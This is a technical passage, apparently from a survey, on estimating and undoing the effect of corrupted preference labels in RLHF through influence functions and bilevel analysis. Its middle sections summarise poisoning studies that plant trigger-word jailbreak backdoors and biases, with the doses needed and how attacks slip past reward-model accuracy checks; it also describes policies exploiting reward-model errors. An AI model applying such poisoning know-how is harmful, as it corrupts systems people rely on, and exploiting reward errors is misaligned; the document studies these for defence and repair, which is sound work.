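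Koh and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging about using influence estimates to rank groups by their effect. On five datasets, they removed groups making up between 0.25% and 25% of the training data and retrained simple classifiers. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. In a separate language task, they grouped examples by the crowdworker who wrote them, much as a developer might group comparisons by labeller. The correlations there were 0.77 to 0.86. But they also construct cases where the influence estimate has the wrong sign, and their classifiers had convex losses with a single best solution, which a neural reward model does not have.

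The policy step fails for a different reason. At the poisoned policy, the slope of the probability of A with respect to the gap is 4 × (1/17) × (16/17) = 0.22, so the predicted increase for the true change of 1.79 is only 0.40. But the odds of A grow exponentially with the gap and rise by a factor of 6⁴ = 1,296. A developer who knows the reward change can avoid this error by using the exact formula, at least when there are few enough responses to list.

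A smaller β makes the linear estimate less accurate, even though the estimate is multiplied by 1/β. With β at 0.1, the poisoned policy would pick A about 0.1% of the time. The linear estimate would put that rate below 2% after the labels are corrected, but the true rate would be above 99.99%. A low β makes the policy very sensitive to reward changes when two responses are nearly tied, but it also pushes the policy far from ties, where small reward changes barely affect its choices. The estimated influence can therefore be small even when the removed labels had nearly eliminated a response.

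*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives an upper bound that does not rely on linearization. For single-step responses, the total variation distance between the old and new optimal policies is at most the largest change in any score divided by 2β. Because this distance cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when every score changes by less than 2β. It is therefore uninformative in the example, where 2β is 0.5 and the correction amounts to raising A by 0.90 and lowering B by 0.90. Xu also proves that without regularization, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the policy completely from one response to another if the two are tied.

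### Multi-stage influence functions

So far the policy has been an ideal one that can take any set of probabilities. A real policy has parameters θ, and changing them for one prompt also affects its outputs for other prompts. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, showed how to trace influence through two networks trained in sequence. They studied pretraining followed by fine-tuning, but the derivation applies whenever parameters from one stage enter the loss of the next.

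For RLHF, let F(θ, φ) be the policy's training loss, which is the KL penalty minus the expected reward. At the best policy the gradient of F with respect to θ is zero. Differentiating that condition shows how θ must move when φ does, and combining it with the influence function for the reward model gives

Δθ ≈ −(∇²_θθ F)⁻¹ (∇²_θφ F) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_S.

Read from right to left, the formula first multiplies the removed pairs' gradient by the reward model's inverse Hessian, which gives the change in φ. Multiplying by the mixed derivative ∇²_θφ F gives the resulting change in the policy's gradient, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian of the policy's loss gives the change in θ. The earlier formula for dπ/dφ is the special case in which θ can produce any distribution.

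Chen and colleagues tested their version on small image classifiers by deleting individual pretraining examples and repeating both pretraining and fine-tuning. When fine-tuning left the pretrained layers fixed, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.62 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and 0.47 on MNIST. This setup is the closer parallel to RLHF, in which the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains. Replacing the inverse Hessians with identity matrices cut the MNIST correlation to 0.17, so the inverse Hessians improve the predictions, though they take the most compute. When fine-tuning also changed the pretrained layers, the CIFAR-10 correlation fell to 0.40.

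That last case needs an extra assumption, because the pretrained weights are only a starting point and do not appear in the fine-tuning loss. Chen and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, so the final weights depend mathematically on them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the same idea for language models in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*. In the two pairs of models they checked, fine-tuning moved the weights by at most 8% of their original length.

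They then put factual questions to a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters and used influence scores to look for the sentences that contained the answers. Multi-stage scores found more of these sentences than single-stage scores when damping was small. The advantage nearly vanished with more damping, and even the best results were far from perfect. The published formula also omits a constant factor, the weight of the added penalty. This omission does not affect the ranking, but it means the scores cannot directly estimate how far a deletion would move the model.

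Fine-tuning also differs from RLHF in the source of its training signal. When Chen and colleagues tripled both the number of fine-tuning examples and the number of training steps, the average influence of pretraining examples fell from 0.22 to 0.15, since the new data partly replaced their influence. Policy training has no labels of its own that could have this effect. Its rewards come from the reward model, so longer training should bring the policy closer to the optimum for those rewards, including any errors in them. This prediction follows from the objective, and fine-tuning experiments cannot confirm it.

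### When the policy learns by reinforcement learning

The multi-stage formula assumes that the policy has reached an optimum. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of updates, and each update uses responses that the policy has just written. To follow influence through such a run, one has to track how a small difference in θ develops from one update to the next. With one update per batch of responses, the difference evolves roughly as

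Δθ_(t+1) ≈ (A_t + B_t) Δθ_t + C_t Δφ.

A_t describes how an existing difference propagates through an update on the same responses. B_t describes the effect of the changed policy generating different responses, and C_t describes the effect of scoring responses with a changed reward model.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives the A and B terms, under the names "optimization effect" and "sampling effect". It removes one piece of the policy's experience from a single update, so the disturbance enters once and then spreads through later updates. A preference pair never appears in the policy's experience, but deleting one changes the rewards throughout training, so the C term is needed at every update.

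In tests on two simulated robots, Liu and colleagues compared predicted effects with the results of removing data and retraining. Including the sampling effect barely changed the rank correlation, which was 0.192 with it and 0.191 without it on one robot, and 0.218 either way on the other. A simpler method that ignores later training scored 0.055 and 0.138. Leaving out the sampling effect would reduce computation, but the tests covered only two consecutive rounds, and removing a little experience changes a policy much less than removing 50 poisoned labels. Sampling could matter a great deal in the two-response example. If the poisoned policy wrote four responses to the prompt, there would be a 78% chance that none was A, in which case the corrected score for A would not affect that update.

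Tracing influence through reinforcement learning is also unreliable in language models, even without a learned reward model. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and gave some responses a bonus for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the boosted responses lowered the rate of this behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random responses changed nothing. The bonus had therefore strengthened the behaviour, and a good tracing method should have been able to find the boosted responses.

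The gradient-based methods did more than four times better than chance, but so did ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, which uses no information about the behaviour. On two of three random seeds, this ranking matched or beat the best targeted method. Separating individual responses within a training step was harder still. One method scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, then 0.53 when Nautiyal sampled new responses from the same model. This was a small study by one independent researcher, but its bonus followed a simple rule. Tracing a preference pair would also require an accurate estimate of how that pair had changed the reward model, so retraining with and without the suspect pairs is still the more dependable way to measure their effect on a policy.

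## What poisoning experiments show about the path from labels to policy

Researchers who study data poisoning train on a clean preference dataset, train again after corrupting a known fraction of it, and compare the results. A developer who retrains the reward model and policy from scratch can use these results to predict the effect of deleting bad pairs, because deleting most of them from a dataset that is 5% poisoned leaves one that is perhaps 1% poisoned. The results are only a rough guide for a developer who wants to correct existing models, because nearly all of these studies measure how training on corrupted pairs affects the models, and few measure what effect remains after the pairs are deleted.

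### Different doses for the reward model and the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured the reward model and the policy separately. They poisoned a random fraction of about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset by adding a secret trigger word to the prompt and swapping the labels, so that the more harmful response counted as preferred. They trained Llama 2 reward models on the resulting data, then used PPO to train Llama 2 policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They aimed to create a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger.

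The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter reward model and the policies trained on its scores. The middle columns show how often the reward model gave the safer of two responses the higher score.

| Pairs poisoned | Safer response wins, no trigger | Safer response wins, with trigger | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% | No backdoor |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | No backdoor |
| 3% | 74% | 38% | Backdoor only with a second pass of PPO |
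| 4% | 74% | 30% | No backdoor |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | Backdoor |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | Stronger backdoor |

Poisoning even 0.5% of the preference data, or 212 pairs, cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts to about 42%. Corrupting the policy took roughly ten times as many poisoned pairs. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall at any poisoning rate, so a standard test of the reward model would have missed the attack every time.

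Part of this gap comes from measuring the reward model by its accuracy. A reward model that picks the safer response 42% of the time is close to guessing, so it pushes the policy only weakly towards harm. But when the poisoning rate rose from 4% to 5%, accuracy fell by only two points, while the policy went from refusing harmful requests to complying with them. Accuracy ignores the size of the score differences, and Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model became more confident in its wrong answers as the poisoning rate rose. A higher rate also put more triggered prompts into PPO, because reward model training and PPO used the same prompts.

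This reuse of prompts matters for deletion because a preference pair can contribute both a label to the reward model and a prompt to policy training. If a developer deletes the labels but keeps the prompts, the corrected reward model will train the new policy to respond safely to the trigger. That is good behaviour, but the counterfactual policy would never have seen those prompts.

The 5% threshold also depends on the training setup. At 3%, the attack worked when PPO ran for two passes. It also worked when all the poison concerned a single topic, though it then had little effect on other topics. A developer who tests a policy and finds no backdoor can't conclude that the reward model is clean, because the same reward model could produce a backdoor in a later policy that trains for longer.

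### When the reward model looks normal

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy write longer answers. They compared flips chosen by an algorithm with flips chosen at random from pairs where the shorter answer had won.

| Labels flipped | Reward model prefers the longer answer | Policy's average answer | Reward model prefers the safer answer | Policy's harmful answers |
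|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 63 tokens | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 5%, at random | 46.1% | 74 tokens | 69.9% | 13.7% |
| 5%, by algorithm | 50.2% | 86 tokens | 69.0% | 9.9% |

When the algorithm chose which labels to flip, the policy's answers became 36% longer. The poisoned reward model preferred the longer answer half the time, so someone who examined it alone might have concluded that it had no length bias. The bias shows only in comparison with a clean reward model, which prefers shorter answers. Random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers without visibly changing the reward model's safety accuracy. This comparison includes no measure of spread across random seeds, so some of the difference could be noise.

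In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tracked the effect of poisoned preference data over several rounds of policy training. They added preference pairs that favoured responses mentioning a chosen company or group in a positive or negative tone. These pairs made up 1% of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset or 4.6% of the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy had 11 billion. In each round, the policy generated 32 responses per prompt, the reward model selected the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the selected responses.

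On HH-RLHF, the poisoned reward models preferred a planted response to the originally preferred one 88% of the time on average, compared with 22% for a clean reward model. Their accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%. By the researchers' criteria, the attack on the policy succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. In ten of the twelve positive cases, at least 95% of the top-ranked responses mentioned the target favourably after three rounds. In five other cases the figure was 3% or less.

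The attacks' success depended heavily on how often the policy mentioned the target before these rounds began. Every attack succeeded where that rate was above 5.3%. As in the two-response example, the reward model can only reinforce what the policy writes. If the rate is the same for every prompt, a batch of 32 responses has about an 82% chance of containing at least one mention at a starting rate of 5.3%, compared with 15% at 0.5%.

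Baumgärtner and colleagues also used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned policies' responses, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to correcting the reward model alone. After the first round, the clean model mostly passed over the planted responses. Once most of a policy's responses mentioned the target, the clean model picked them too, presumably because it had few others to choose from. The researchers did not train on these choices, so it is unclear whether more rounds with the clean model would have repaired the policy. The result suggests that repair becomes harder the longer the poisoned loop has run.

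### Removal trials on models trained with DPO

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models using DPO, which has no separate reward model. They poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF so that a trigger would make the model mention a particular name or topic. The average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b, so how much poisoned data is dangerous depends on the model. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

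The frequency of mentions rose roughly exponentially with the dose. For Llama-3-8b and "Tesla", the fitted curve is

log(frequency) = 143.37 × (poisoned fraction) − 7.41.

In the fitted curve, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. This implies that retraining with 1% poison instead of 3% would eliminate about 94% of the mentions. But such a curve can't hold at every poison level, and the one for "Trump" in the same model predicts an impossible frequency of 189% at 3% poison.

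Poison was far more effective in the supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference learning. For the small model Phi-2, the average effect rose from 3.6 points to 86. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred responses from their comparisons. Rando and Tramèr did this in their experiments, as did Baumgärtner and colleagues. A developer who deletes a preference pair should therefore check whether its preferred response also helped train the reference policy.

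Fu and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors from finished models. One method fine-tuned the model on triggered prompts with good answers, which requires knowing the trigger. The other, negative preference optimization (NPO), used a copy of the poisoned responses to lower their probability. The table counts mentions in 8,552 responses for four of the eight cases.

| Model and target | Poisoned | After fine-tuning | After NPO | Never poisoned |
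|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b, "Trump" | 7,397 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| Llama-3-8b, "immigration" | 5,492 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, "Trump" | 7,125 | 26 | 0 | 33 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, "Starbucks" | 8,340 | 135 | 38 | 0 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the planted behaviour, but they did not reproduce the clean model. In three of these cases, NPO stopped the model from using a word that the clean model used occasionally. In the "Starbucks" case, some of the backdoor survived. The trials also counted only mentions, although the poison had done other damage. In the "Trump" attack on Qwen-1.5-14b, the share of responses that a judge model rated more helpful than the dataset's answers had fallen from 58% to 26%. The trials did not test whether removing the backdoor reversed this drop.

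Another trial came closer to deleting data. The attack poisoned 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset to make responses less helpful. The researchers then trained on only the tenth of the pairs that an automatic filter rated highest. The attack's effect fell from 48 points to 8 for Llama-3-8b and from 50 to 6 for Qwen-1.5-14b, so some of it survived the loss of 90% of the data. This drop is also hard to interpret, because training on a tenth of the pairs means far fewer updates, which could weaken an attack by itself.

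### What theory adds about doses

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many pairs an attacker must add to produce a chosen policy. In their simplest case the attacker writes the whole dataset, rewards are linear in fixed features, and the policy has a matching form. Roughly, the numbers are

RLHF: at most λ‖ω‖² / 0.28, and DPO: about λ‖θ − θ_ref‖² / 0.28.

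Here ω is the set of reward parameters that makes the target policy optimal, θ and θ_ref are the parameters of the target and reference policies, and λ is the weight of a penalty on large parameters. Nika and colleagues conclude from these results, and from their extension to datasets with honest pairs, that the further the target policy is from the reference policy, the better DPO resists attack relative to RLHF.

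The size of this advantage depends on the penalty. If both methods use the same features, the formula for the optimal policy implies ω = β(θ − θ_ref), so the RLHF figure is β² times the DPO figure. With β at 0.1, RLHF would need at most about 1% as many poisoned pairs as DPO. The gap arises because RLHF penalizes the reward parameters, while DPO penalizes the policy's distance from the reference, which is ten times as large here. Rescaling the penalty would remove the difference. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, so it ignores the limits of real PPO runs. Those limits may partly explain why low poisoning rates had little effect on Rando and Tramèr's policies.

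Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, considered an attacker who can only flip labels. Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of n fixed features. For pair i, let d_i be the difference between the two responses' features, g_i the difference between their scores and q_i the share of labels favouring the first response. At the best fit,

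Σ q_i d_i = Σ σ(g_i) d_i.

The labels affect the reward model only through the sum on the left, which is a vector of n numbers. When there are many more pairs than features, very different sets of labels can give the same sum and so the same reward model. Kusaka and colleagues used this to prove upper and lower bounds on the number of label flips needed to reach a target policy, and to find versions of existing attacks that need fewer flips.

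They tested the idea on the RLHFPoison attack, training the models with DPO. On HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, they reached a similar result with 20 to 30% fewer flips. Llama-2-7b's answers were still 87% longer than normal, compared with 108% under the original attack. The reduction in flips was 8 to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907 pairs, and there was no reduction on a dataset with fewer pairs than features. Training could change all the models' parameters, so the fixed-feature theory applied only approximately.

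A developer therefore can't always tell from a corrupted reward model which labels corrupted it. A search that starts from the bad scores might select the wrong pairs, and deleting them could repair the scores while leaving the poisoned pairs in the log. If the developer later trained a reward model with different features on that log, the deletions might no longer offset the poisoned pairs, and the bad scores could return.

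Deleting a flipped label doesn't restore the honest one. Suppose 100 labels favour response A by 70 to 30, and an attacker flips 20 of the labels for A, making the split 50 to 50. Deleting the flipped labels leaves 50 to 30, or 62.5% for A. The share would be the same if the developer had never used those 20 labels, but without the attack it would have been 70%.

### When a developer finds only part of the poison

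Rando and Tramèr's results suggest how an incomplete deletion would affect the reward model and the policy. Suppose 5% of the pairs are poisoned, and a developer finds and deletes four fifths of them, then retrains both models from scratch. About 1% of the remaining pairs are poisoned. A developer who tested only the policy would conclude that the deletion had worked, because at that poisoning rate the policy had no backdoor. But the reward model picked the safer response on triggered prompts only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for a clean reward model.

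Removing most of the poisoned data can also leave much of its effect in place. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so their results apply to preference data only by analogy. They used a model that always answered in German to write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the second model answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others.

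The ordinary lists may provide a useful contrast. A model trained only on the poisoned lists can associate the difference with writing numbers, but adding the ordinary lists can help it associate the difference with the name instead. A preference dataset could contain a similar contrast. If a contractor labels dishonestly only when a prompt mentions one company, the honest labels for other companies could help the reward model link the bias to that company's name.

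Clarke and colleagues model the strength of the learned behaviour as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how similar the two kinds are, and a and c are constants. With their illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500, q = 1) and 100,000 clean examples, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.76. Deleting 80% of the poison reduces this only to 0.40, and deleting 90% reduces it to 0.25. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, the model began to learn the behaviour from about 500 poisoned ones.

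In this formula, deleting poison always weakens the behaviour if the clean data stay the same, but replacing it with clean examples can strengthen the behaviour. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists, a fully poisoned set produced no German answers, while a set with 30% poison produced 58.7% German answers. A preference dataset is unlikely to be fully poisoned, but one contractor's labels on one topic could be. If a developer found most of those labels and replaced them with honest comparisons bought on the same topic, the remaining poison might have more effect. Nobody has tested this with preference pairs, and Rando and Tramèr saw no such rise between 0% and 10% poison.

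The same experiments cast doubt on checking a suspect batch by training a small model on it alone and seeing whether the model misbehaves, although this takes little compute. The 5,000 German-influenced lists would have passed that check. A more reliable check is to train on the full dataset with and without the batch, then test both the reward model and the policy on prompts that contain the suspected trigger.

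## When the two models shape each other: the bilevel formulation

In iterated training, preference labels shape the reward model, the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy generates the responses that people compare in the next round. A preference pair can therefore affect later comparisons and every reward model fitted to them.

### How a policy changes the next comparisons

Extending the earlier two-response example shows the effect. As before, β is 0.25, honest labellers prefer A three times out of four, and 50 poisoned labels favour B. But now, in each round, the developer draws 180 pairs of responses from the current policy and has honest labellers compare them. The developer then refits the reward model on these new comparisons plus the 50 poisoned labels, and trains the policy using the refitted model.

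A pair of identical responses gives the reward model no information. If the policy picks A with probability p, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the pairs contain both A and B. A policy that picks A half the time produces 90 of these useful pairs. On average, honest labels favor A in 67.5 of them and B in 22.5. The 50 poisoned labels also favor B, so the next policy picks A 43% of the time. That policy produces slightly fewer useful pairs, which gives the poisoned labels slightly more weight. After a few more rounds, the policy settles at about 40%.

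If the policy starts out picking A only 20% of the time, the probability of A instead falls over four rounds to 17%, 12%, 5% and 0.3%. The labellers are as honest as before, but they see fewer useful pairs from the start because the policy rarely produces A. Without the poisoned labels, the policy would pick A 99% of the time from either starting point.

### Two ways to nest the problems

Let L(φ, θ) be the loss of a reward model with parameters φ on comparisons generated by a policy with parameters θ, and let J(θ, φ) be the policy's objective, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Each function depends on both models. A bilevel problem optimizes one model in the outer level and requires the other to be the best response to it.

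PARL, a method from Chakraborty and colleagues, puts the reward model on top:

minimize L(φ, θ*(φ)) over φ, where θ*(φ) maximizes J(θ, φ).

Ding and colleagues write out the same ordering for language models. Writing derivatives as subscripts, the slope of the upper problem is

dL/dφ = L_φ − L_θ J_θθ⁻¹ J_θφ.

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which treats the comparisons as given. The second term accounts for how new scores change the policy and therefore the comparisons it generates. As a side effect, the loss can fall when the policy moves to pairs whose labels are easier to predict, as well as when the reward model gets better at predicting labels. In Ding and colleagues' version, the extra term raises the probability of pairs whose labels the model already predicts well. They avoid the inverse matrix by expressing the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does. That leaves a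 single network, so their method has no separate reward model to correct.

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, keep PARL's ordering but object to its method. Differentiating the policy's best response requires that response to be unique, and such methods usually ensure this by assuming that the lower-level problem is strongly convex. The reinforcement learning objective is not convex, so they argue that the implicit gradient is not well defined. They instead add a penalty that grows as the policy falls further short of the optimum for the current reward, and they prove that the resulting algorithm converges.

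The other ordering puts the policy on top. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's reaction into account. According to *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), STA-RLHF, which Makar-Limanov and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the language model the leader and the reward model the follower. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, adopt the same ordering:

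maximize J(θ, φ*(θ)) over θ, where φ*(θ) minimizes L(φ, θ).

They argue that it suits a loop in which developers train the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates. The choice of leader also affects training. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) derives one algorithm from each ordering. When the policy leads, the algorithm trains the reward almost to convergence on the current policy's data, then updates the policy for a few steps. When the reward leads, the algorithm makes only conservative updates to the reward.

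Ordinary iterated training follows neither ordering. Developers train each model against the current version of the other and ignore how it will react. If that process settles, it settles where each model is the best response to the other:

L_φ(φ, θ) = 0 and J_θ(θ, φ) = 0.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop more generally, in models that change the data they are later trained on. It calls a model stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) recounts that a model can be stable without being the best one once its effect on the data is counted, and vice versa. For the same reason, mutual best responses generally differ from the solution a leader would choose.

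### The removal formula

To find what a deletion does to a settled loop, give the removed set S a weight w in the reward model's loss. At w = 1 the pairs count fully, and at w = 0 they are gone. When w changes by a small amount dw, both models have to move so that both conditions still hold:

L_φφ dφ + L_φθ dθ + L_φw dw = 0

J_θθ dθ + J_θφ dφ = 0.

L_φφ is the reward model's Hessian, and L_φw is the summed gradient of the removed pairs. L_φθ measures how the reward model's gradient shifts when the policy generates different comparisons. J_θφ measures how the policy's gradient shifts when the scores change. The second equation gives the policy's movement:

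dθ = −J_θθ⁻¹ J_θφ dφ.

Substituting this into the first gives

dφ = −(I − M)⁻¹ L_φφ⁻¹ L_φw dw, where M = L_φφ⁻¹ L_φθ J_θθ⁻¹ J_θφ.

For a full deletion, dw is −1. If the policy has no effect on the comparisons, L_φθ and M are zero, and the formula reduces to the influence function for one-pass training. Otherwise, M describes one round of feedback, in which a change in the scores moves the policy, which changes the comparisons, which move the scores again. If the effect shrinks with each round, (I − M)⁻¹ equals I + M + M² + …, with one term for each round.

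The derivation applies the implicit function theorem to mutual best responses. By this theorem, if a set of equations holds and the matrix of its derivatives is invertible, the solution changes smoothly with the inputs, at a rate found by solving linear equations. The formula estimates the rerun counterfactual because it lets the later comparisons change. In the fixed-log counterfactual, the later comparisons stay as the developer recorded them, so M drops out and the one-way formula applies.

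*Certified Minimax Unlearning with Generalization Rates and Deletion Capacity* (Liu, Lou et al., 2023) derives a similar removal formula for models in which one set of parameters minimizes a function f and another maximizes it. It replaces the ordinary Hessian with a "total Hessian", f_φφ − f_φθ f_θθ⁻¹ f_θφ, which equals L_φφ(I − M) when L and J are both f. If f is strongly convex in one set and strongly concave in the other, adding calibrated noise makes the corrected parameters provably hard to distinguish from retrained ones. A reward model and a policy have different objectives and satisfy neither condition, so this guarantee does not extend to their removal formula, which is so far only a derivation.

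### Feedback strength

Reducing each model to a single number makes the effect of M easier to see. Let φ and θ measure how far the reward model and the policy are from the counterfactual pair, and let d = 1 be the removed set's direct effect on the reward model:

φ = d + 0.5θ

θ = φ.

The policy copies the reward model's error, and half of the policy's error returns to the reward model through later comparisons. Both errors are 1 in the first round, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, and they settle at 2. In general, if the first-round error is d and a fraction m of the policy's error returns, both errors settle at d/(1 − m).

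| Feedback strength m | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 6.51 | 10 |

When m is 0.9, the same bad data eventually have ten times their direct effect, but the error grows slowly and reaches only about two thirds of that level after ten rounds. A developer who measured the damage after three rounds would find 2.7 times the direct effect and might not expect it to grow much further. When m is negative, later comparisons partly correct the error. At m = −0.5, the loop removes a third of it even if no one deletes any data.

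At m = 1 the errors grow without limit. For m > 1 the formula still gives a value (−10 at m = 1.1), but the loop never reaches it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) contains a one-dimensional example with the same structure, including the lack of a solution at m = 1. According to the general theorem, as stated in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point when the data respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves. The theorem doesn't apply if the loss isn't strongly convex and smooth.

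In the two-response loop, m can be worked out exactly. It comes to

m = s(1 − 2p)/β,

where s is the share of the labels favouring B that are poisoned. At the point where the loop settled, p is about 0.40 and s about 0.70, so m is 0.54. Had there been only 30 poisoned labels, the policy would have settled at 67% and m would have been −0.82. The sign changes because a policy that already prefers A produces fewer mixed pairs when it moves further towards A. That reduces the honest evidence for A and pulls its score back down. For given values of p and s, halving β doubles the feedback in either direction. A weak KL penalty therefore strengthens the feedback as well as magnifying reward errors.

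Estimates become sensitive to small errors as m approaches 1. If m is 0.9 but a developer measures 0.95, the predicted effect doubles from 10 to 20. Damping, which researchers add to make Hessians invertible, makes the predicted effect too small. If it overstates the reward model's curvature by 10%, both the direct effect and the feedback shrink, and the prediction falls from 10 to 5.

### When the policy anticipates the reward model

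A policy that leads also takes into account how its responses will change the reward model. Its optimality condition gains a term:

J_θ − J_φ L_φφ⁻¹ L_φθ = 0.

The removal formula also changes. L_φφ includes the removed pairs' curvature, so deleting them alters the policy's condition even before the scores change, because the pairs also affect how easily the policy can change the reward model. Computing the effect of a deletion now requires third derivatives of L, since the new condition already contains second derivatives.

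Bad data can do more or less harm when the policy anticipates its effect on the reward model. Suppose the policy in the two-equation model maximizes φθ − θ²/2, which is the score φ for each unit of behaviour minus a quadratic penalty. If it takes φ as given, it chooses θ = φ, as before. If it anticipates that φ = d + mθ, it chooses θ = d/(1 − 2m). At m = 0.25, anticipation raises the policy's error from 1.33 to 2, and from m = 0.5 upwards the error has no limit, since the policy always gains by shifting the reward model further. At m = −0.5, anticipation lowers the error from 0.67 to 0.5, because the policy limits behaviour that would receive lower scores from later labelling.

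Gauthier and colleagues study a setting where the new labels are always honest. They prove that a leading policy acts as though it were trained on an effective reward,

r_φ(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩.

The influence function I(x, y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when response y gets slightly more weight in its training data. The vector ḡ is the reward's gradient averaged over the policy's responses. Their product, the parameter-steering term, estimates how much the policy's future scores would rise if the reward model were trained on y. An overrated response scores well now, but its score will drop once people have compared it and the reward model has learned from their labels. The steering term subtracts that expected drop.

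Standard iterated training leaves out the term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this omission causes what they call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining has corrected those scores, the policy is exploiting other errors.

The proofs make the mild assumptions that the space of prompts and responses is compact, the functions are smooth, and the policy gives every response some probability. They also assume that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so the reward model has a single best fit. The researchers acknowledge that large neural reward models do not satisfy this last assumption.

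Computing the steering term exactly would require inverting the reward model's Hessian. Foresighted policy optimization (FPO) instead replaces the inverse with the identity matrix and ḡ with the gradient for the response in question. The correction lowers a response's score when the reward model overestimates its probability of winning a comparison, and raises the score when the model underestimates it. One variant measures this error by querying an oracle for the true preference. The other estimates it from how the predicted preference changed between the last two versions of the reward model.

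They tested both on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which served as the policy and was trained through low-rank adapters. The reward model was a DeBERTa network in which only the final layer was trained. A frozen copy of the Llama model replaced human labellers. In each of 500 iterations, the policy generated eight responses to a prompt, each at most 32 tokens long. The highest-scoring response became the policy's next training example and one side of a new comparison for the reward model. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the finished policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

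| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| FPO without them against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| FPO with oracle preferences against FPO without | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The 63.22% is hard to attribute to foresight alone, because that variant used the oracle to choose among responses and standard training did not. The oracle also scored responses by their probability under the frozen Llama model that the policy started from, so the correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. The variant without oracle preferences is the fairer test of foresight. It had a small advantage (p = 0.029), with ties on 46% of the questions, and each method was trained only once.

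The experiment tests a way to train a policy, not a way to remove data. It has no removed set and no counterfactual pair, so the win rates don't measure how well a correction would work. It is relevant to removal because the steering term contains L_φφ⁻¹L_φθ, the half of M that carries the policy's influence back to the reward model. In this small loop, a rough estimate of that half was enough to change the resulting policy.

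### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The removal formula requires each model to be at a locally unique optimum, the matrices L_φφ, J_θθ and I − M to be invertible, and training to have nearly converged. Gauthier and colleagues checked the first condition in a simulated task with a small neural reward model, computing the Hessian of its loss at 81 points along a run of 4,000 iterations. The smallest eigenvalue was negative every time, and reached −10.2. The loss therefore curved downwards in at least one direction, so the reward model was not at a minimum at any of these points.

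Even there, the approximate steering term produced policy gradients fairly close to those from the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction. That is reassuring about the direction of a training step, but a removal estimate also needs the right size, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. Both versions also used the same non-convex loss, so their agreement doesn't show that either would match retraining.

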